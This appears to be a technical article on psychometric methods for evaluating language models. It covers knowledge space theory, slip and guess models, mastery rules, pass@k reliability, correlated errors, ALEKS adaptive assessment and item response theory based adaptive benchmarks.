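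The construction can still go wrong. If each table contains only one distance, a model can convert it without searching the table, and the arrow from table reading to the composite is false. A model might also solve the composite but fail one of the parts because the separate item uses an unfamiliar format. The evaluator therefore has to give the parts and the composite to the same models and look for any that solve the composite but fail a part. Such tasks are also much easier to write for tables and unit conversions than for legal advice or laboratory planning, where even specialists may disagree about what the parts are.

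## Deciding from noisy answers that a skill is mastered

A prerequisite graph limits which knowledge states are possible, but an evaluator still has to work out which one a model is in. The only evidence is a set of right and wrong answers, some of which may be slips or lucky guesses.

### The basic local independence model

*Special issue on knowledge structures* describes the basic local independence model as the theory's standard way of handling such errors. Each item *q* has a slip rate β_q, which applies to test takers who have mastered it, and a lucky-guess rate η_q, which applies to those who have not. If a test taker is in state *K*, the probability that *R* is exactly the set of items they get right is

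P(*R* | *K*) = ∏_{q ∈ K∖R} β_q × ∏_{q ∈ K∩R} (1 − β_q) × ∏_{q ∈ R∖K} η_q × ∏_{q ∉ K∪R} (1 − η_q).

The first product covers slips, the second covers right answers on mastered items, the third covers lucky guesses, and the last covers wrong answers on items the test taker has not mastered. If π(*K*) is the share of the population in state *K*, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each state after the test:

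P(*K* | *R*) = π(*K*) P(*R* | *K*) / Σ_L π(*L*) P(*R* | *L*),

where the sum runs over all states *L*.

Suppose a model answers one item on each of the five mathematical skills. It gets addition, multiplication and quadratic equations right, and fractions and linear equations wrong. The structure has no state {a, b, e}, so it implies that at least one answer was a slip or a lucky guess. Assume that every item has a 10% slip rate and a 5% lucky-guess rate, and that the eight states are equally likely beforehand. The most probable state is then {a, b, d, e}, at 56%, in which case the model slipped on linear equations. The next is {a, b}, at 30%, in which case it guessed the quadratic. With four-option multiple-choice items, the guess rate might be 25%, which would make {a, b} about twice as likely as {a, b, d, e}. Even if the model can solve quadratic equations but not linear ones, this calculation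 counts the result as a slip or a guess.

Doignon and Falmagne consider lucky guesses so damaging that they advise against multiple-choice questions. To estimate slip rates, they take assessments in which the same problem type happened to come up twice and the student got at least one right, and count how often the other answer was wrong. This treats one right answer as proof of mastery, which is reasonable only if lucky guesses are rare.

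The rates can be impossible to determine from some data. If 70% of test takers solve a single item, perhaps 70% have mastered it and nobody slips, or perhaps everyone has mastered it and 30% slip. Adding items can resolve the ambiguity, but not for every knowledge structure. The model also assumes that an item's slip rate is the same for everyone who has mastered it, whatever else they know. *Special issue on knowledge structures* reports that data from millions of ALEKS users cast doubt on this assumption, because slip and guess rates changed systematically with the item's difficulty relative to the student's state.

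Multiplying the probabilities is valid only under local independence, which means that for a given knowledge state, an error on one item doesn't change the probability of an error on another. *Probabilistic Knowledge Space Theory* calls this a strong assumption because it requires the student's ability to stay the same throughout the test. A language model that answers each item in a new conversation doesn't get tired or learn from earlier items, so in this respect it meets the assumption better than a student does. But its errors on different items can have a common cause, such as a table format it misreads.

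Suppose an evaluator gives a model three items on one skill, with the same slip and guess rates as before and even odds of mastery, and the model gets all three wrong. If slips are independent, a model that has mastered the skill would slip on all three with a probability of one in 1,000, and the probability of mastery falls to about 0.1%. If one formatting problem causes all three slips together, that probability is one in ten, and the probability of mastery is still about 10%, so an evaluator who assumed independence would be far too confident that the model lacks the skill.

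### Three rules for mastery

The simplest rule is a fixed success rate, such as 8 right out of 10. If the items are independent and the model's true success rate is *p*, the probability of passing is

C(10, 8) *p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + C(10, 9) *p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰,

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items out of *n*. A model with a true rate of 0.9 passes 93% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.6 passes 17% of the time. These errors add up in a long profile. If a model has a true rate of 0.6 on each of 100 skills, the rule will credit it with about 17 of them. Requiring 40 out of 50 instead reduces the 17% to 0.2% and raises the 93% to 99%, but needs five times as many items.

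Another rule is to credit the skill once the probability of mastery exceeds a threshold, say 95%. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which many tutoring programs use, updates this probability after each answer. If the current probability is *m*, the slip rate is *s* and the guess rate is *g*, then

after a right answer: *m*(1 − *s*) / [*m*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *m*)*g*]

after a wrong answer: *ms* / [*ms* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *g*)].

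For students, the method also accounts for learning between questions, but an evaluator testing a finished model can leave that out. With a slip rate of 10%, a guess rate of 20% and a starting probability of 50%, two right answers raise the probability of mastery to 95%. After 8 right answers out of 10, it is 99.96%.

That figure is so high because the method allows for only two kinds of test taker, those who succeed 90% of the time and those who succeed 20% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 60% is neither, but 60 right answers out of 100 fit the 90% group slightly better. The method would then report mastery with 99.9% confidence, and more questions would usually raise the confidence further.

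To use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, an evaluator chooses the success rates that define a master and a non-master, and the error rates to accept. Suppose a master succeeds 90% of the time and a non-master 60%, and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance each of passing a non-master and failing a master. After each answer, the evaluator updates the ratio of the probability that a master would give the answers so far to the probability that a non-master would. A right answer multiplies this ratio by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The evaluator credits the skill when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, denies it when the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise asks another question.

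Under this rule, a model passes after eight right answers in a row, or after 11 right and one wrong. By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of about 12 questions for a master and 9 for a non-master, although the true averages are slightly higher. A fixed-length test with similar error rates needs about 20. A model that truly answers about 77% of questions correctly passes about half the time.

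After 8 right out of 10, the ratio is only 1.6, so the test would continue. Bayesian knowledge tracing gave mastery a probability close to 1 after the same answers, because it compared a master with someone who succeeds 20% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to define non-mastery as well as mastery.

### Parts, wholes and unequal items

A model can pass a threshold on every part of a task and still usually fail the whole task. If a task has ten steps, each with a success rate of 0.9, and errors are independent, the model completes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. To complete the task 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99% on each step. If the errors always occurred together, the model would complete the task 90% of the time, and a model that detects and corrects its errors could do better. An evaluator who knows only the success rates of the parts can't tell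 which case applies.

The same arithmetic can make a model appear to violate a prerequisite. Suppose a model gets each step of any equation right 95% of the time. If the linear-equation items are word problems with five steps, it solves about 77% of them. If the quadratic-equation items are bare equations with two steps, it solves about 90%. With a threshold of 80% for both, the profile lists quadratic equations as mastered but not linear ones, although the model handles every step equally well. In Cui and colleagues' data, the question about two cars has the same problem. Their rule makes it a prerequisite for much easier questions.

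Chance alone can also produce violations. If a model's true success rate is 0.9 on a prerequisite and 0.8 on an advanced skill, and passing each requires at least 8 correct answers out of 10, the model will fail the prerequisite and pass the advanced skill about 5% of the time. In a graph with 100 such pairs, the evaluator should expect about five apparent violations even if none is real.

To avoid the first problem, the evaluator can match the items for length and difficulty or set a separate threshold for each skill. A threshold can also be relative, such as a fraction of the best score any model achieves on the skill. Using more items per skill reduces only the second problem.

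### Any attempt or every attempt

A language model normally produces its answer by random sampling, so it may solve an item on one attempt and fail on the next. If *p* is the success rate on a given item and attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

P(success in all *k* attempts) = *p*^*k*.

AI researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance of success in all k attempts pass^k. For an item with a success rate of 0.6, pass@5 is 99% but pass^5 is 8%.

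An evaluation has to calculate these probabilities for each item before averaging them. If a model always solves half the items and never solves the other half, its average is 50%, and so are its pass@10 and pass^10. A model with a 50% chance of solving each item also averages 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9% and its pass^10 is 0.1%. A knowledge state, which lists the items a model has mastered, describes the first model exactly but the second poorly.

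Models of both kinds exist. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. The agent talked to a simulated customer and used software tools, and a program checked whether the final records were correct. Five of the models show the range:

| Model | Average success | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved |
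|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average success rate. Kimi-K3 solved 476 tasks at least once, compared with 360 for GPT-6 Astra, but the number of tasks solved on every attempt was more than three times as high for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra either always or never solved 75% of the tasks, so a list of mastered tasks would describe it fairly well. For Kimi-K3, the figure was 20%. The basic local independence model can't represent this difference between the two AI models because it uses the same slip rate on a given item for all test-takers.

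The simulated customer's wording also varied between attempts, so some of the inconsistency may come from sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues counted technical failures, such as connection errors, as unsuccessful attempts.

Other recent measurements also find large gaps. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when they had to succeed in all three attempts rather than at least one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define an item's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², which is 0 when the success rate *p* is 50% and 1 when a model always or never solves the item. They combined this with other measures, such as robustness to tool failures, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability across 15 models. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that researchers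 too often report a success rate from a single run and rarely state how many runs they used.

The instability may be limited to a few tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the median task's score barely changed over repeated runs, but that only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time. An evaluator could save money by running every task twice and repeating only those with mixed results. But a task with a 90% success rate would give the same result twice 82% of the time, so it would usually look stable.

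Even 20 attempts leave considerable uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that a model that never succeeds in testing may still have a success rate above zero. If it fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, which matters if the skill is dangerous. The true rate could be as low as 86% for a model that succeeds every time.

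### Conditions of the test

A model's success rate depends on the conditions under which it is tested. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a score as a function of the model's ability, the benchmark version, the prompt or agent set-up, the computing budget and the grading method. Testing with a fixed computing budget can understate what a model can do and change which of two models looks better. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compares harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, on 17 programming tasks. Which harness did better depended on the model and on whether a task had to be solved in at least one of three attempts or in all three.

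Tasks that give partial credit need another threshold, the score that counts as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026) sets it at 0.75 and also tests other cut-offs. With cut-offs between 0.70 and 0.80, the ranking of models by success on all three attempts stayed much the same (a rank correlation of at least 0.89 with the original). With a cut-off of 0.90, the correlation fell to 0.74.

A prerequisite can hold under some conditions and fail under others. Suppose a model solves 99% of quadratic equations using an algebra program, but only 80% of linear equations, which it solves without the program. With a mastery threshold of 75%, the model has mastered both skills, but with a threshold of 90%, it appears to have mastered quadratic equations without their prerequisite, linear equations. If the evaluator takes the program away, the model's success rate on quadratic equations may fall below its rate on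 linear ones.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

Repeating an item averages out random errors, but some errors recur on every attempt. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports results for 12 models that answered each question eight times with the answer options reordered. Depending on the model, they gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 12.1% to 27.0% of questions.

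Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more repetitive, and so harder to detect by asking again. The study used two sizes of the Qwen3 model, which can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, and collected eight answers to each problem in five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four options, the probability for the larger model rose from 61% to 74%. It would be 33% if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems that a model got wrong more than half the time, from 37% to 14%.

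Taking the majority answer over several attempts doesn't solve this problem either. If a model gets an item right 40% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority of three attempts is right only 35% of the time. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tests whether models can check the steps of mathematical solutions, reports that GPT-OSS 20B fell from 76% to 32% on one measure when its answers were chosen by a vote over several attempts. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three runs of Gemini scored 77.4% on questions about videos, compared with 78.5% for a single run. That difference could be chance, but the vote clearly didn't help much. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) generalizes this by multiplying a model's error rate by a factor that depends on the correlation between the errors in different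 samples. When the correlation is 1, the factor is also 1, so extra samples don't reduce the error rate.

Different items on the same skill are usually more informative than repeated attempts at one item. If *M* is the number of items and *N* the number of attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

(τ² + *w*/*N*) / *M*,

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates across items and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). More attempts reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both. Suppose a model always solves half of the possible items on a skill and solves the other half 60% of the time, so that its true average is 80%. With a budget of 40 attempts, trying 40 items once each gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Trying four items ten times each gives about 11. Treating those 40 attempts as if they were 40 separate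 items would wrongly suggest the smaller figure.

The formula assumes that the items are independent draws from everything the skill covers. If all 40 present their data in a table format that the model misreads, the model can fail them all for that one reason, and the evaluator will only discover it by using another format.

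## Choosing the next question from the set of possible states

The basic local independence model gives every knowledge state a probability once a test is over. In 1988, Falmagne and Doignon described a way to update these probabilities after each answer and use them to choose the next question. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give every state in the structure a starting probability. If the evaluator knows nothing about the test taker, all states start equal.
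2. For each skill, add up the probabilities of the states that contain it. The sum is the current probability that the test taker has mastered the skill. Ask an item on the skill whose sum is closest to 0.5, and break ties at random. This is the half-split rule.
3. After a right answer, multiply the probability of each state that contains the skill by a number greater than 1. After a wrong answer, do the same for each state that lacks it. Then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
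4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one state has a very high probability or the test reaches its maximum length.
5. Report the most probable state.

Step 3 applies Bayes' theorem if the multiplier is (1 − β)/η after a right answer and (1 − η)/β after a wrong one, where β is the slip rate and η the lucky-guess rate. The order of the answers doesn't affect the final probabilities. Doignon and Falmagne also cite a proof that the probability of the true state converges to 1 if the test taker never slips or guesses. The proof assumes the true state belongs to the structure.

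### Eight states in three questions

In the five-skill example, four of the eight states contain linear equations (*d*), so the first question is on *d*. If the test taker never slips or guesses, each answer eliminates half of the remaining states:

| State | Answers | Inferred without a question |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | *d* wrong, *b* wrong, *a* wrong | lacks *c* and *e* |
| {a} | *d* wrong, *b* wrong, *a* right | lacks *c* and *e* |
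| {a, b} | *d* wrong, *b* right, *c* wrong | has *a*, lacks *e* |
| {a, b, c} | *d* wrong, *b* right, *c* right | has *a*, lacks *e* |
| {a, b, d} | *d* right, *c* wrong, *e* wrong | has *a* and *b* |
| {a, b, c, d} | *d* right, *c* right, *e* wrong | has *a* and *b* |
| {a, b, d, e} | *d* right, *c* wrong, *e* right | has *a* and *b* |
| {a, b, c, d, e} | *d* right, *c* right, *e* right | has *a* and *b* |

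After a right answer on *d*, fractions (*c*) and quadratic equations (*e*) each split the remaining states evenly, so the evaluator could ask about either one next. Every possible set of answers leads to one of the eight states, even if the model being tested has mastered a topic without its prerequisite.

Now suppose every item has a slip rate and a lucky-guess rate of 0.1. Each state starts at 0.125, and the overall probability of a right answer on *d* is 0.5. After a right answer, each state that contains *d* rises to 0.125 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.225, and every other state falls to 0.125 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.025. The probability that the test taker has mastered multiplication rises from 0.75 to 0.95, although the evaluator has not asked about it. The probability of mastery is now 0.475 for fractions and 0.45 for quadratic equations, so the next question is on fractions.

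If the test taker gets fractions and then quadratic equations wrong, {a, b, d} has a probability of only 63%. The half-split rule then selects a new item on linear equations and continues through the same three skills. If all the answers still fit {a, b, d}, its probability passes 95% at the seventh question. Seven questions is more than the number of skills, but without prerequisites the same procedure would need 11 to reach 95%.

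An evaluator who only needs to be sure of each skill separately, rather than the whole profile at once, can stop sooner. After four answers that fit {a, b, d}, that state has a probability of 79%, but the probability of mastery for each skill is already above 90% or below 10%.

### Where the saving comes from

A sequence of *n* yes-or-no answers has 2ⁿ possible outcomes, so a test needs at least log₂ *N* questions in the worst case to distinguish *N* states. Eight states need three questions and 32 need five. Doignon and Falmagne's algebra example has 37 problem types and 4,615 states, so it needs at least 13 questions. A test reaches this minimum only if it can keep splitting the remaining states evenly enough.

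The half-split rule cannot beat this bound, so a shorter test has to come from having fewer states. If all 32 combinations of five skills are possible and equally likely, the probability that the model has a given skill stays at 50% until the evaluator asks about it, so the test takes five questions in any order. Prerequisites shorten the test by ruling out combinations, and a false prerequisite shortens it as much as a true one.

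A test can also be shorter on average if some states are much more common than others and the evaluator knows which ones.

Errors make the test longer. If errors reverse 10% of answers, each answer provides at most about 0.53 bits of information, while an error-free answer can provide one bit, enough to halve a set of equally likely states. Even with ideal questions, reaching near certainty then takes almost twice as many answers as it would without errors.

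### Selection by information

Psychologists have developed similar rules for cognitive diagnostic adaptive testing, which estimates a profile of separate skills instead of a position on one scale. Cheng's *When Cognitive Diagnosis Meets Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2009) is an early treatment. These tests use a Q-matrix to record which skill or skills each item requires. Fisher information, the usual criterion in ordinary adaptive testing, does not suit them because it measures precision on a continuous scale.

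In *A Likelihood-Based Profile Shrinkage Algorithm for Efficient Cognitive Diagnostic Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026), Tang and Cheng review the main alternatives. One uses Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain the evaluator still is about the profile:

H = −Σ π(α) log π(α),

where π(α) is the current probability of profile α. Entropy is zero when one profile is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For each available item, the evaluator calculates the entropy that would remain after a right answer and after a wrong one, averages the two according to how likely each answer is, and chooses the item with the lowest average.

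If every item tests one skill and all the slip and guess rates are the same, the entropy rule makes the same choices as the half-split rule. It does better when some items are noisier than others. Suppose one skill has a 50% probability of mastery and its only item is multiple choice with a 25% guess rate, while another has a 30% probability of mastery and an open-answer item with a 2% guess rate. If both items have a slip rate of 10%, the half-split rule chooses the first item, which provides about 0.34 bits of information, while the entropy rule chooses the second, which provides about 0.62 bits.

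Another family of rules uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two profiles would respond to an item:

D(α‖α′) = Σₓ P(*x* | α) log [P(*x* | α) / P(*x* | α′)],

where *x* is either a right or a wrong answer. The evaluator takes the current best estimate of the profile, calculates its divergence from every other profile, and chooses the item with the largest total. Cheng's version weights each rival profile by its current probability, so the test concentrates on telling the leading profile from its most plausible rivals.

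These methods normally allow all 2ᴷ profiles of *K* skills. By the log₂ bound, they need at least *K* error-free answers in the worst case, even if each item tests several skills. The calculations also become slow, because ten skills give 1,024 profiles to consider for every candidate item. Tang and Cheng's algorithm uses only the most likely profiles when choosing an item, which in their simulations saved much of the computing time without making the estimates less accurate.

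### The procedure in ALEKS

In *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory* (2021), Uzun, Doble and two colleagues at ALEKS describe how the tutoring system applies the procedure to four or five million students a year. A typical course has 300 to 600 problem types. The college placement test has 314, and its structure contains about 10²³ (2⁷⁷) states. Even if every answer reflected what the student knows and every question halved the remaining states, finding the student's state could take 77 questions.

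The initial ALEKS assessment has at most 30 questions because students and teachers found longer tests too much, and one question does not count towards the result. The other 29 have at most about 537 million possible sequences of right and wrong answers, so they cannot identify one state among 10²³. ALEKS therefore starts with probabilities based on earlier students' results and can leave some problem types uncertain. It generally treats a type as mastered if the probability of mastery is above 80%, not mastered if it is below 20%, and uncertain otherwise. The reported state omits uncertain types, so it may understate what the student knows.

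In step 3, the multipliers are about 35 for a right answer and 5 for a wrong one, which correspond to a lucky-guess rate of about 2% and a slip rate of about 20%. Starting from even odds, a right answer raises the probability of mastery to 97%, but a wrong answer lowers it only to 17%. Students can also click "I don't know", which has a multiplier of about 50 and lowers the probability to 2%.

No computer can update 10²³ probabilities between questions. Doignon and Falmagne recommend the direct method only for domains of up to about 50 problem types. For larger ones, ALEKS divides the problem types into groups and runs a linked assessment on each. In the five-skill example, the groups might be {a, c, e} and {b, d}. If we consider only the skills in each group, the first has five possible states (∅, {a}, {a, c}, {a, e} and {a, c, e}) and the second has three (∅, {b} and {b, d}).

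The system searches all the groups for the most informative question. If the student gets *d* right, the system updates the second group directly. It then temporarily adds *d* to the first group, updates the probabilities there, and removes *d*. This raises the probability of *a*, which *d* requires, and of *e*, which requires *d*. With five skills the division saves nothing, but in a large domain the groups have far fewer states in total than the whole structure. The groups' results may conflict, for example if one includes fractions but the other leaves out multiplication, so a final step combines them into one valid state.

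### How accurate the inferences are for students

ALEKS checks the profile with the question that does not count, which is on a problem type chosen at random. In the college placement test, over 90% of problem types are not otherwise tested, so the check mostly measures how accurate the inferences are. Uzun and Doble report results from 3.1 million assessments between 2012 and 2020. *An Evaluation of a Placement Assessment for an Adaptive Learning System*, by Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues, adds 116,276 assessments from a newer placement test for schools, taken between March 2022 and January 2024. The table gives the percentage of check questions that students answered correctly, with each category's share of the questions in brackets.

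| Assessment | Mastered | Not mastered | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth-grade mathematics | 79.4% (33.3%) | 11.0% (49.7%) | 42.8% (17.0%) |
| College algebra | 74.0% (28.3%) | 11.0% (61.0%) | 42.7% (10.7%) |
| College placement | 83.8% (47.4%) | 10.2% (35.8%) | 44.9% (16.8%) |
| School placement | 83.4% (42.4%) | 8.4% (33.6%) | 42.2% (24.0%) |

These are good results for so few questions, but a wrong answer in the "mastered" column could be a slip or a false mastery. If the slip rate is 20% and the guess rate is 2%, slips could explain all the wrong answers in the two placement tests, but about 8% of the masteries in college algebra would be false. The same rates imply that students have mastered between 8% and 12% of the problem types that the four tests list as not mastered. Most errors are probably near the boundary of the student's reported state. In the college placement test,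 students correctly answered about 70% of check questions just inside that boundary, 27% of those just outside it, and almost none of those far outside it.

Accuracy in the college placement test changed little after the tenth question. Matayoshi and two colleagues used data from more than 1.4 million assessments to develop a rule for stopping early, and estimate that it could shorten the average assessment by over 26% while keeping it highly accurate. The newer school placement test covers up to 501 problem types with at most 16 questions, including the check question. It uses a neural network to estimate the probability that a student would answer each problem type correctly, so its results are stronger evidence for inferring knowledge from few answers in general than for the 1988 procedure.

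Doignon and Falmagne compare ALEKS with a conventional algebra test in California. After a correction for slips, the correlation between prediction and answer in ALEKS was 0.67. On the Californian test, the average correlation between a single question and the total score was about 0.36. The comparison favors ALEKS because its figure pools hundreds of problem types, so predicting more wrong answers on the harder types raises the correlation. Before the correction, the pooled correlation was 0.58, but the median for individual problem types was 0.43.

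Some evidence also comes from outside the system. After the University of Illinois adopted ALEKS for mathematics placement in 2007, withdrawals from three courses fell by between 49% and 67% in a year. But students could also use ALEKS to study and then retake the test, so better placement may not be the only reason.

### Language models

No published evaluation appears to have run the half-split procedure on a language model, although an obscure or older one may exist. Steiner and Hochweber use knowledge spaces to score the advice models give about learners. Cui and colleagues apply the theory to models' own answers but use the whole question set.

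The procedure would be easy to run on a model if the questions were short. A model doesn't lose patience after 30 questions, so an evaluator could ask the 77 or more that the college placement test would need. If each question were an agent task that cost several dollars, the budget could easily limit the test to about 30 questions. The evaluator would also need several questions per skill, because the half-split rule often selects the same skill again to check for slips. ALEKS has many versions of each problem type, but a benchmark may contain only one or two.

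The closest existing work is a cognitive diagnostic test by Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*. The test gives each model a graded score on 100 skills and has no knowledge states or prerequisites. To choose the next item, it multiplies *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance of a right answer, by the number of skills the item requires. *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 0.5, much as in the half-split rule. After each answer, the test uses correlations between skills among 3,048 earlier models to update its estimates for skills that the item does not test.

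Arda and colleagues tried this on 200 other models. After 20 adaptively chosen questions, the estimated profiles predicted scores on five benchmarks with an average error of 6.1 percentage points, the same as after 100 randomly chosen questions. Much of this accuracy came from the earlier models, since the error was only 9.5 points before a new model had answered anything. With all 7,618 available answers, the error was 4.2 points.

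The skill profiles improved much more slowly. After 100 adaptively chosen answers, their average correlation with the profiles based on all the answers was only 0.53, compared with 0.45 after 100 randomly chosen answers. Twenty answers were enough to estimate a model's benchmark scores fairly well, but even 100 left considerable doubt about which skills it was better or worse at than other models.

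## Adaptive testing on a single ability scale

Arda and colleagues' test attempts a skill profile, but most adaptive tests for language models estimate a single number, the model's ability. These tests use item response theory to choose the questions and interpret the answers.

### The logistic formulas

In the two-parameter logistic model, the probability that a test taker with ability θ answers item *j* correctly is

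P_j(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ − b_j))).

The difficulty b_j is the ability at which this probability is 50%. The discrimination a_j is positive and determines how steeply the probability rises around that point. Ability and difficulty share one scale, usually set so that test takers' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the discrimination is 1.5, an average test taker has a 95% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty −2, 50% for an item of difficulty 0, and 5% for an item of difficulty 2.

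The three-parameter model adds a lower limit c_j to allow for lucky guesses:

P_j(θ) = c_j + (1 − c_j) / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ − b_j))).

In the calibration step, evaluators estimate these parameters from the answers of earlier models. They then keep the parameters fixed while they test a new model.

### Information and the testing loop

Fisher information measures how much an answer to an item can be expected to narrow down the test taker's ability. For the two-parameter model it is

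I_j(θ) = a_j² P_j(θ)(1 − P_j(θ)).

An item's information is largest, at a_j²/4, when its difficulty equals the test taker's ability. With a discrimination of 1.5, a matched item has information of 0.56, while an item two units too easy has only 0.10, because the test taker will almost certainly get it right. Information adds across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Twenty matched items therefore give a standard error of about 0.3. The same precision would take about 111 of the easy items.

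For the three-parameter model, the information is the square of the slope of P_j divided by P_j(1 − P_j). If the lower limit is 0.25, the matched item's information falls from 0.56 to 0.34, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 33 items instead of 20.

An adaptive test repeats a short loop:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0.
2. Select the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
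3. Give the item to the model and score the answer.
4. Estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.
5. Stop if the standard error is below a chosen limit or the budget has run out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1.5 and the evaluator starts from a normal distribution over ability with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A right answer on an item of difficulty 0 raises the estimate, the most probable ability, to 0.49. The next item then has a difficulty of 0.49, and a wrong answer lowers the estimate to 0.13. The model has about an even chance of getting each item right, as with the half-split rule for knowledge states.

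### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, 2025) applied adaptive testing to language models still in training. They calibrated a separate two-parameter item response model for each of six benchmarks from the published results of 102 language models. They then tested six other language models, each at 61 to 94 checkpoints (versions saved during training). An early checkpoint may do little better than chance while a late one solves hard items, so no fixed set of items suits both.

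They used two main measures. For the first, they estimated a model's ability on one benchmark, used it to predict the model's rank on another benchmark for the same capability, and counted how many places the prediction was off. The second is the total of all the ups and downs between checkpoints, divided by the net change over training. A steady rise would score about 1. With 100 items per benchmark, the averages were:

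| Items | Score | Rank distance | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Percentage correct | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random | Ability estimate | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive | Ability estimate | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement in rank prediction came from scoring by ability, which gives less weight to items that separate models poorly. Choosing items adaptively mattered more for the variation. With 500 items, adaptive selection barely improved rank prediction (8.3, compared with 8.4 for random items scored by ability), but it still cut the variation by more than half.

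Hofmann and colleagues also tried a single ability scale for all six benchmarks. One model they evaluated, Amber-6.7B, becomes less truthful during training. Its TruthfulQA score fell, but its estimated ability on the common scale rose because the calibration emphasised the TruthfulQA items that follow the general trend. The researchers also tested versions with two to five abilities per benchmark. These did not fit the data consistently better than versions with one, and they kept a separate single scale for each benchmark. With only 102 models, a second ability would have been hard to detect unless it was large.

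### Static subsets

Two earlier methods, tinyBenchmarks (2024) and metabench (2025), also use item response theory but give every model the same small selection of items. In Hofmann and colleagues' comparison, both predicted ranks nearly as well as adaptive testing. The rank distance was 9.8 for tinyBenchmarks (100 items per benchmark) and 8.7 for metabench (143 on average). But tinyBenchmarks had a variation of 30.5, worse than with randomly chosen items. A fixed subset makes it easier to share the test and compare models item by item, so it may be the better choice for a public leaderboard.

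### ATLAS

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a system for testing finished models. They calibrated three-parameter item response models for five benchmarks on the answers of more than 3,000 language models from a public leaderboard, and set aside a tenth of the language models for testing. ATLAS picks each question at random from the five most informative, to avoid using the same questions every time. It gives at least 30 questions and stops when the standard error of the ability estimate falls to a set limit, 0.1 in the strictest version.

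On HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, ATLAS needed an average of 41 items from a bank of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for estimates based on 100 random items.

An error of 0.157 is larger than the stopping rule implies, since a standard error of 0.1 corresponds to an average error of about 0.08. Much of the excess on HellaSwag came from using different estimation methods for the short test and the whole bank. When Li and colleagues used the same method for both, the error was 0.087. On WinoGrande and GSM8K, it was still about 0.14, so the standard errors there were probably too small. One possible reason is that the items are not locally independent. *Enough Is Enough*, a LessWrong post on the diminishing returns to adding benchmark items, points out that the information from dependent items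 can't simply be summed.

ATLAS can also estimate a model's percentage score on the whole bank by combining the observed answers with predicted probabilities for the remaining items. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with the error from 100 random items.

| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | ATLAS error | Error with 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
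| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC | 89 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

ATLAS was less accurate on three of the five benchmarks, so its main advantage is a shorter test. Even that advantage is doubtful on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. If a random sample's error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, 70 random items would have an error of about 3.1 points, which is lower than ATLAS's error with 70 items. An evaluator who only wants a percentage, and whose questions cost little to run, may do just as well with a random sample.

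### When stronger models do worse

In both logistic formulas, a model with higher ability has a higher chance of success on every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that varying the discrimination doesn't change this, because it affects only the size of the stronger model's advantage. Neither formula can represent a weaker model being truly better at some item.

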